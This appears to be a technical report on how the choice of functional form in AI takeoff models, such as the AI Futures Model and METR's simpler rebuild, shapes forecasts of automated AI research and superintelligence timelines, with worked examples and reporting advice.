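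Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Many statistical models assume that random shocks are small and continuous, which can bias estimates of λ and β when the data contain such a jump. Erdil and colleagues therefore allow for sudden jumps. They also compare the assumption that each unit of research effort has its own luck with the assumption that all research done at the same time shares the same luck. The choice between the two substantially changes the estimates of λ, β and r. The pattern of random shocks is thus part of the functional form, even though later simulations leave it out.

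Researchers have much less data on language models. Ho and Whitfill had only one average rate of software progress for each field, so they used Bayesian estimation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured research effort by counting published papers. Given their model and prior beliefs, r for language models has a 90% probability of lying between 1.07 and 3.21. The 90% credible intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include 1.

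Ho and Whitfill also measured effort at OpenAI directly. They put continuous annual growth rates since late 2022 at 1.3 for compute spending, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency. With a weight of 0.67 on compute, effort grew at about 1.15, so r is about 0.96. For language models, measuring effort by company inputs instead of papers therefore lowers r from a central estimate of about 1.9 to just below 1.

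Compute's weight hardly affects this estimate of r, because staff and compute spending grew at fairly similar rates. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which gives compute a weight of 0.59. Counting only research staff but including their equity, and using a broader definition of research spending, raises the weight to about 0.75. Across this range, r changes only from 0.99 to 0.93. The weight matters much more for the forecast, since under Cobb-Douglas the value of r needed for an explosion on fixed hardware rises from 2.4 to 4 across the same range.

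Both measures of effort omit research done elsewhere. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from computer vision, and OpenAI's records leave out the academic work OpenAI uses. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs grew more slowly than those of AI companies, so including them would raise the estimate of r. Chan and colleagues point out that past software progress may have depended on growing compute, which would make the estimate too high.

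It is also hard to estimate λ and β separately from a single average growth rate. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculated from these that progress would become ten times as fast within 17 months. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, β would be 0.36 and the tenfold speed-up would take about 44 months. The data barely favour one pair over the other, so the faster forecast depends heavily on the prior beliefs used in the estimation.

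### Measuring the loop's strength directly

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing σ by measuring how strongly research effort currently responds to AI capability. In their calibration, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration was 15% more research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the actual gain since February 2025 was roughly 9%.

The method assumes that companies minimise costs, dividing their budgets so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research effort. With constant returns to scale, an input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, whatever the functional form. If compute for experiments takes half of the research budget, 1% more of it adds 0.5% to research effort. The growth rate of research effort is therefore an average of the inputs' growth rates, weighted by their shares of spending.

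The same property gives another way to estimate the response to capability, if effective AI labour is inference compute multiplied by a power of capability. Cunningham and colleagues infer from earlier work on the trade-off between training and inference compute that one more index point has the same effect as 15–30% more inference compute. Multiplying that percentage by inference's share of research spending gives the percentage rise in research effort.

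To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers if a point is worth 30%, and all of it if a point is worth 15%. Cunningham and colleagues know of no data on this share, but they think it is probably still low compared with spending on people and experiments. With a share of 10%, research effort would rise by only 1.5–3% per point.

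This result is lower than 9% partly because the 9% figure relies on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic engineers reported for themselves, and people are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If a fourfold gain applies to an input with a weight of one third, research effort rises 1.6-fold, or about 3% per index point. However, the estimates of the trade-off between training and inference date from 2023, before coding agents, and come from separate studies of different tasks. They may miss the value of an AI that can do work that no number of copies of its predecessor could do.

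The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on r, which in turn depends on the estimated growth of algorithmic efficiency. The table uses Cunningham and colleagues' values for the other inputs, including a threefold yearly rise in research effort.

| Estimated yearly growth of A | r | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, at frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
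| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole training process) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole training process) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, a 9% gain would be above the threshold, but a 3% gain would still be well below it. Kaplan's remark about compute is also relevant here, because researchers who overestimate the growth of compute will underestimate the growth of A. Correcting this error would raise r and lower the threshold.

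Another limit of this local estimate is that the 9% is an average over 16 index points. If the gain per point started at zero and rose steadily, it would reach about 17% by the end of the period, which is above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues have no series of measurements to show how fast it is rising.

A forecast needs measurements of the elasticity for at least two different ratios of labour to compute. Even an exact measurement at today's ratio would not identify the functional form, because functions with the same elasticity today can diverge once labour outgrows compute.

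Suppose labour's elasticity falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while labour grows fourfold relative to compute. In a CES function, the ratio of labour's elasticity to compute's varies as (L/E)^ρ. Here it falls from 1 to 0.67, so ρ is log 0.67/log 4, or about −0.29, and σ is about 0.77. This assumes that the weights stayed constant. If AI took over new tasks over the same period, both σ and changes in the weights could have contributed to the fall.

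Cunningham and colleagues also separate the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broader ones that matter to the economy. AI could improve quickly at optimising code while improving slowly at work whose results are hard to check. The loop would then accelerate without a similar acceleration in AI's other abilities. Measuring research effort would reveal the narrow acceleration but not the gap between the two kinds of ability.

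### Evidence that could separate the forms

Giving teams random budgets of labour and compute would avoid the main weakness of company records, which is that managers choose the two inputs together. Suppose progress typically varies between similar teams by a factor of two, and that some teams get ten times as much labour as the rest, with the same compute. With equal weights on labour and compute, their research effort should rise 1.8-fold if σ is 0.5 and 3.2-fold under Cobb-Douglas. Separating these predictions by twice the standard error would take about 13 teams in each group if λ is 1, and about 51 if λ is 0.5. Some other teams would need ten times as much of both inputs, because otherwise a low λ could look like a low σ.

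To learn whether raw compute or near-frontier experiments are the right input, the company would have to vary not just each team's budget but also the size of the model the team is trying to improve. Half of the teams could work on a small model and half on one that takes 100 times as much compute to train, all with the same budget. If raw compute is the input, both groups should make similar progress. If near-frontier experiments are the input, the group with the large model can run only a hundredth as many. With equal weights, its research effort would be about 2% of the other group's if σ is 0.5, and 10% under Cobb-Douglas.

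Ho and Whitfill suggest a related test of whether algorithms found in small training runs also work in large ones. If most do, researchers can rely on small experiments and compute is a weaker bottleneck. They acknowledge that testing this at the largest scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. They also want experiments on how much software progress comes from better data. Their results would be harder to interpret, because AI systems could produce or filter data.

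Surveys could also ask research managers what would happen if their company's largest model grew tenfold while the research budget stayed the same. The answers could help separate the effects of raw compute from those of near-frontier experiments. They would reflect managers' beliefs, but those beliefs already determine how companies divide their budgets.

METR's expenditure-horizon test, published in July 2026, measures how much AI agents can speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as their research budget grows. The expenditure horizon is the amount of spending at which people and agents achieve the same speed-up. From interviews with contributors to the project, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found some improvements more cheaply than this, but made almost no further progress after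 spending a few thousand dollars per run.

This plateau is evidence against the common assumption that research effort has constant returns to scale and λ is constant. Under that assumption, doubling the spending on labour and compute together should always raise progress by the same percentage. A shortage of experimental compute is not an obvious explanation, because the agents' budget covered both inference and the chips for their experiments. People could still find improvements, which suggests that the task had not reached its ceiling. More likely, the agents could find only certain kinds of improvement, as in a task-based model where AI can do only some tasks.

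The evidence is still limited, because the agents' curve comes from a single run on one small model. Repeating the test with successive generations of AI would be more informative. If the plateau stays at the same level, extra AI labour has rapidly diminishing returns. If it rises with each generation, better AI is expanding the range of improvements that agents can find, and a takeoff model should represent capability separately from the number of AI workers.

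The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold in six months. This is hard to reconcile with a Cobb-Douglas function with fixed weights, which predicts constant shares of spending. A CES function with fixed weights could explain the rise only with a very high σ. If better models made AI work ten times cheaper over those six months, a 100-fold rise in spending on it relative to experiments would require a σ of about 3. If AI work became only three times cheaper, σ would have to be above 5.

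More plausibly, coding agents became able to do work that only people could do before. In a task-based model, this raises the automated share and shifts spending towards AI even if σ is low. OpenAI may also have been slow to adopt agents and then caught up, in which case its earlier spending did not reflect the agents' value. Data on which tasks the agents took over, and when, would help distinguish these explanations.

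The same shift makes estimates of r that assume balanced growth less reliable. Suppose inference averaged 5% of research spending over the six months, while people and experimental compute grew threefold a year. The 100-fold rise in inference would increase the growth of research effort from threefold to about 4.5-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled each year, dividing the growth rates would give an r of 0.73 instead of 1. But algorithmic efficiency may not yet reflect the extra effort, so 0.73 could be misleading. With monthly figures for each input and for algorithmic efficiency, modellers could estimate the response and its delay together.

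## Measuring how much of the forecast comes from the form

When several functional forms fit the same historical data, a modeller can measure how much the choice between them affects the forecast by solving the model with each one.

1. List every form that the model fixes by assumption, including the exponent on A, the way labour and compute combine, the automation rule, the time step and any ceiling.
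2. Choose alternatives that the historical record does not exclude.
3. Refit each alternative to the same history and the same present growth of A.
4. Compute the time to each stated milestone, including at least one near and one distant milestone.
5. Compare how much the times vary across forms, with the parameters fixed, and across plausible parameter values, with the form fixed.

### A worked example

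Suppose AI has just taken over all of a company's research. Compute is fixed, AI labour is proportional to A, λ is 1, and labour and compute have equal weights. A and both inputs start at 1, and A is tripling every year, a continuous growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.10.

Choosing the form here means choosing σ. Every σ fits the past equally well if labour and compute grew at the same rate before the takeover. The uncertain parameter is β, because the modeller does not know how fast research effort grew. If effort tripled every year, r and β are both 1, but if it grew only 1.73-fold a year, r is 2 and β is 0.5.

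The law of discovery then becomes

change in A = ln 3 × R(A) × A^(1−β)

where R(A) is research effort when AI labour equals A. The time for A to grow X-fold is

t(X) = (1/ln 3) ∫ A^(β−1)/R(A) dA, from 1 to X

The last two columns give the value of the integral, which the modeller divides by ln 3 to get years.

| σ | R(A) | Integral, β = 1 | Integral, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2A/(1+A) | (X − 1 + ln X)/2 | √X − 1/√X |
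| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | √A | 2(√X − 1) | ln X |
| 2 | (1+√A)²/4 | 8[ln((1+√X)/2) + 1/(1+√X) − 1/2] | 4 − 8/(1+√X) |

For example, with σ = 0.5, β = 1 and X = 10, the integral is (9 + 2.30)/2 = 5.65. Dividing by 1.10 gives 5.1 years.

| σ | Years to 10×, β = 1 | Years to 1,000×, β = 1 | Years to 10×, β = 0.5 | Years to 1,000×, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 458 | 2.6 | 29 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.9 | 56 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
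| 2 | 3.4 | 17 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

With σ = 2 and β = 0.5, the integral never exceeds 4, however large X is. A therefore reaches infinity after 4/ln 3 ≈ 3.6 years, about three months after it passes 1,000.

The form has little effect on the time to the first tenfold increase. Changing σ from 2 to 0.5 lengthens that time by 37% to 49%, while changing β from 0.5 to 1 nearly doubles it. For a thousandfold increase, the same change in σ multiplies the time by 8 to 27, and the change in β multiplies it by 5 to 16. σ accounts for 18% of the variance in the logarithm of the table's times at 10× and 51% at 1,000×. These percentages depend on which values the modeller includes, so a report of them should state the ranges.

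The table also holds λ at 1, although λ = β = 0.5 fits the history of tripling effort just as well as λ = β = 1. Under Cobb-Douglas, using 0.5 instead of 1 for both shortens the time to 1,000× from 56 years to 17, so a full comparison would also vary λ.

### Two ways to get the comparison wrong

Changing the form without refitting it also changes the model's values for today's research effort and growth. Suppose that, in the units used, labour is 1 and compute is 100 today. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, research effort is 10. Switching to σ = 0.5 with the same weights reduces it to about 2, and A initially grows by 24% a year instead of tripling. With β = 1, the first tenfold increase in A then takes 10.9 years, compared with 3.9 under Cobb-Douglas.

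Refitting δ and the weights makes the model match today's growth and elasticities again, and the time falls to 5.1 years. The mismatch before refitting accounted for almost six years of the seven-year difference.

The opposite mistake is to vary the parameters but keep a single form. A modeller who used only Cobb-Douglas in the example would report between 6 and 56 years for 1,000×, while the full table ranges from 3 to 458 years. Drawing more values of β from the same range would not widen the interval. Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis does vary σ, but only between research tasks and within one set of equations.

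### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. In December 2025 it released the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding and how quickly superintelligence will follow.

The model uses two CES functions. The first combines coding tasks with a ρ of −2 (σ ≈ 0.33), which makes the tasks strong complements. The second combines coding labour with experimental compute to measure how many useful experiments the company can run. Its median ρ is about −0.15 (σ ≈ 0.87). Before combining them, the model raises labour to a power of roughly 0.5 and compute to a power of roughly 0.65 to allow for diminishing returns.

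Research effort is that result multiplied by research taste, which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Effort then enters Jones's law.

Where taste enters the equations is an important choice of form. Because taste multiplies the CES function from outside, doubling taste doubles research effort even when compute is scarce. Better taste alone can therefore make progress accelerate if each doubling of effective compute produces more than β doublings of taste. With Lifland's parameter values, this happened in 38% of simulations. If taste were instead a kind of labour inside the CES function, fixed compute would limit its effect. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.155, no amount of taste could raise effort more than about 90-fold.

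The model's builders chose CES partly because of what Cobb-Douglas implies at extreme values. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that Eli Lifland, one of the builders, objected that Cobb-Douglas gives infinite progress when compute is infinite and labour stays constant. But the builders' range for ρ includes 0, where CES reduces to Cobb-Douglas.

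The builders are also very unsure how fast research would progress with unlimited coding labour, and their 90% interval for the rate runs from 2 to 201. The underlying estimates are for human researchers who get, for example, ten times as much compute, but superhuman researchers might learn to run experiments with much less. The builders regard the CES treatment of coding tasks as standard in economics but not necessarily good, and think it would be more accurate to model how engineers delegate work to AI agents and review the results.

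The group's change of model shows how much its equations mattered. With median parameters, the model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031. The builders' rough breakdown of this five-year difference is below.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less benefit from AI before it can do all coding | about 2 years |
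| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Adding experimental compute as an input | about 1 year |

The two-year item includes diminishing returns to research, which the old model left out by mistake, and a new way of interpolating between today's AI and a superhuman coder, which replaced one that was partly a bug. Roughly three of the five years therefore came from changes to the equations, including corrections.

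A later revision, described in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), provides a comparison because it changed data and parameters but not the equations. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, both shifts of about a year and a half.

Replacing a faster-than-exponential curve for time horizons with an exponential one had a larger effect. With Kokotajlo's December parameters, it delayed the forecast for full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. But most of the apparent effect of the form disappeared when the exponential curve had a faster present growth rate. With a doubling time of about four months, which is closer to the recent trend, it gave 2030. Kokotajlo doubted that the other parameters should stay the same under an exponential curve, especially the time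 horizon that he took to mean full automation.

### METR's simpler rebuild

Kwa's February 2026 model has 8 parameters instead of 33. It predicts when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development, and does not attempt to forecast the takeoff afterwards. In this report's notation, with L for human labour, C for compute and f for the automated share of tasks, its equations are

change in A = [L/(1−f)]^a C^z A^(1−β)

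f = 1/(1 + [G/(CA)]^v)

G is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The exponent v determines how quickly further progress automates the rest, and a and z are the returns to labour and compute.

| Part of the model | AI Futures Model | METR's rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Jones's law | Jones's law |
| Automated share | S-shaped curve that passes 100% | S-shaped curve that approaches 100% |
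| Substitution between tasks | σ about 0.33 | σ = 0 |
| Labour and compute | CES, σ about 0.87 | Cobb-Douglas |
| Speed of automated work | Rises over time | Never a bottleneck |
| Algorithmic progress | Inferred with the help of time horizons | Set at fivefold a year in January 2026 |
| Research taste | Separate equation | Left out |

Kwa dropped time horizons because a single parameter, which controls whether they grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. He thought time horizons were too poorly defined to determine that parameter's value.

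The median forecast for 99% automation was 2032, and METR concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. Lifland's median for full automation of coding was then early 2032, and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. This agreement to within a few years is useful evidence that neither forecast depends on fine details. However, Kwa changed many forms and parameters together, so the comparison is not a controlled test, and the effects of the changes may have cancelled out.

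Some of the changes are large on their own. Automating 99% of tasks raises the limit on coding effort to 1,000 times the human workforce when σ is 0.33, but only to 100 times when σ is 0. Removing full automation and faster-than-exponential growth also delays the forecast, while Cobb-Douglas brings it forward. METR describes Cobb-Douglas as the only change that does this, but assuming that automated work is never a bottleneck should also bring the forecast forward, because it makes AI labour effectively unlimited.

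Kwa defends Cobb-Douglas by arguing that the ratio of effective labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models. Even at the top of that range, the choice between Cobb-Douglas and CES with a ρ of −0.15 makes a modest difference. With equal weights and fixed compute, a hundredfold rise in labour multiplies effort by 10 under Cobb-Douglas and by 6.8 under CES.

In the rebuilt model, β and v affect the date most, but even a β of 0.9 moves the median only to 2034. Labour's weight has little effect because automation and investment make labour and compute grow quickly together. Kwa thinks testing the model on data from before 2026 is infeasible because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

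The parameter ranges in METR's rebuild rule out a software-only explosion, though the same equations could produce one with different ranges. METR instead attributes the result to the S-shaped automation curve and the absence of research taste. With compute fixed, a 1% rise in A increases L/(1−f) by vf%, so progress accelerates if avf is above β. METR's ranges put a at no more than 0.35, v at no more than 0.67 and β at no less than 0.3. This means av is at most about 0.23, which is below β, so progress slows in every simulation.

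### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

The model behind *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's time horizons until they reached a length that the forecasters thought would indicate a superhuman coder. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to exponential growth and 40% to a faster curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this choice of curves in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

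If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction s, then n doublings take T₀[1 − (1−s)^n]/s. Solving for n gives the horizon at time t:

H(t) = H₀ (1 − st/T₀)^(ln 2/ln(1−s))

The exponent is negative, so H reaches infinity when t = T₀/s. With the forecasters' central values of 4.5 months and 10%, that happens after 45 months. The starting horizon H₀ does not affect this date. When a Reddit user reduced H₀ from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the forecast's most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

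Solving the curve for several values of s separates the effect of its shape from the effect of the threshold. The table gives the months until the horizon reaches each threshold if it starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double the first time. The calculation uses 2,000 working hours per year and leaves out any speed-up from AI research.

| Threshold | Exponential | s = 5% | s = 10% | s = 15% |
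|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 45 | 36 | 29 | 24 |
| 10 years | 73 | 51 | 37 | 28 |
| 1,000 years | 103 | 62 | 41 | 29 |

One of the forecasters used a threshold of 1.5 months and Lifland used 10 years. At these thresholds, the 10% curve shortens the wait by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Every figure in the table varies 3.6-fold across the forecasters' 80% interval for the first doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, so the doubling time mattered more than the shape at both thresholds. The shape becomes more important at higher thresholds. Raising the threshold from 10 years to 1,000 years adds 30 months under exponential growth but 4 months on the 10% curve.

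The original model nevertheless fixed s at 10% in every simulation. The critique called this lack of uncertainty unjustified for such an influential number, and Lifland's next version allowed s to vary. The critique also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. They fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one had become infinite while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

A more basic problem was that the model's equation for AI's contribution to research did not fit the past. Run backwards with today's speed-up set to a plausible value, the equation implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

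Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several corrections and agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They also agreed that the model should ideally include uncertainty about the function itself, though Lifland found titotal's alternative less plausible. They argued that excluding every process without good data would exclude highly relevant ones. They expected faster-than-exponential growth mainly because they thought going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to ten-day tasks.

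*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the disagreement to how closely a curve should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. But matching the data would not have settled the disagreement, because both of titotal's curves matched it. Titotal's critique is strongest on the fixed value of s and the failed backward run. The forecasters could have found both problems by varying the form and checking each version against past data. The critique gives little reason to prefer an exponential for forecasts many years ahead, since that is also an extrapolation.

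Later comparisons have not tested the curve directly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%. That average covers many predictions besides time horizons.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario's time horizons with horizons on tasks inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's horizons were 111 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 114 times Google's. Under exponential growth with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a 111-fold shortfall would delay every threshold by about two and a half years. Under the *AI 2027* curve, a lower starting horizon would not change the date when the horizon becomes infinite, which is a good reason not to use that curve when the level of the horizon is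 in doubt.

### Averaging over forms

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, and that disagreement about faster-than-exponential growth led to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways to estimate the capability needed for full automation, one based on company revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

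The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at full automation. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This method also assumes exponential growth, but it extrapolates over only about four doublings, compared with 16 for a time horizon growing from 15 minutes to 10 years.

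Each forecaster assigns weights to the three methods, and the model combines the results. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three gave basically the same answer. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, however, the methods differ only in how they calibrate the automation of coding. They share equations for research effort, taste and discovery, so their agreement provides no evidence about the form of those equations. The update also changed one of these equations to simulate the time needed to retrain a model with new algorithms, and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

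Averaging can give a very misleading forecast when one form has a singularity. In the worked example with β = 0.5, A after 3.6 years is about 18 with σ = 0.5, 52 under Cobb-Douglas and 31,000 with σ = 2. With equal weights, the mean is about 10,000, far from two of the three forecasts. Two weeks later, the singularity at σ = 2 makes the mean infinite, even if that form has a weight of only 1%.

Averaging the times to a milestone has the opposite problem. If one form has a ceiling below the milestone, it never reaches it, so the average time is infinite no matter how soon the other forms do.

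A modeller can avoid both problems by averaging probabilities. The probability for each date is the total weight of the forms in which A has passed the milestone by then. With equal weights and β = 0.5, the probability of having reached 1,000× is one third after 5 years and two thirds after 10. No single form can make this probability infinite, but it still depends on the weights.

Historical data often cannot determine how much weight each functional form should get in a combined forecast. If three forms assign the same probability to the past data, Bayes' rule leaves their relative weights as the modeller set them beforehand. Modellers who combine forecasts should therefore state their weights, explain them, and show how the result changes under different ones.

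### When a forecast misses

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project had to decide how to respond to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

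They responded by comparing the model with several simpler methods. The table shows when each predicts that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, meaning an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
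| Trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Trend in research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model, if a software-only singularity occurs | During 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates differ by less than a year and a half, so the forecast for this near milestone does not depend heavily on any one set of equations. But the methods are not independent. Most use recent data about Anthropic, so an error in those data could move several dates in the same direction.

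The last row comes from filtering, which keeps only the simulations that match the new data. This updates the parameters but leaves the equations unchanged. When fewer than 4% of simulations match, those that do may have unusual parameter values that compensate for a wrong form. Filtering also depends on how much past data the modeller includes. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predictions became slower, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 is less steep than the rise in most simulations that match only the November figure. They considered changes to both the parameters and the equations as explanations for the miss, but reached no strong conclusion.

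Matching a speed-up in AI research does not test the model's assumptions about other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that the model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that surpasses experts in nearly every field as just another milestone. A shortage of data from other fields could slow that step, and METR's findings contain no evidence on whether it would. To measure the effect of this assumption, the modeller would need a version of the model in which progress in other fields requires data from those fields.

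### Reporting a forecast when several forms survive

Before combining the surviving forms, a forecaster should report each form's median time for each milestone and the range from parameter uncertainty. The forecaster should also identify any form with a singularity or a ceiling, and give the level of A at which the modeller stops trusting it. The forecaster can safely give one range for a milestone if all forms give similar times, but otherwise a single median hides the most important disagreement.

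The forecast in the worked example could be written as: "The first tenfold increase takes 2 to 5 years under all three values of σ. A thousandfold increase takes 29 to 458 years if labour and compute are complements (σ = 0.5), 6 to 56 years under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), and 3 to 17 years if they are substitutes (σ = 2). All three fit past data equally well." Readers who have a view about σ can use the range for that value, and others can see that the thousandfold forecast is very uncertain.

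The forecaster should also list the assumptions about form that every version shares, which in the example are Jones's law, fixed compute, continuous time and no ceiling on A. If software reached its limit at 500 times its present efficiency, all three ranges would be too optimistic, and this error would not show up in any of the table's calculations.
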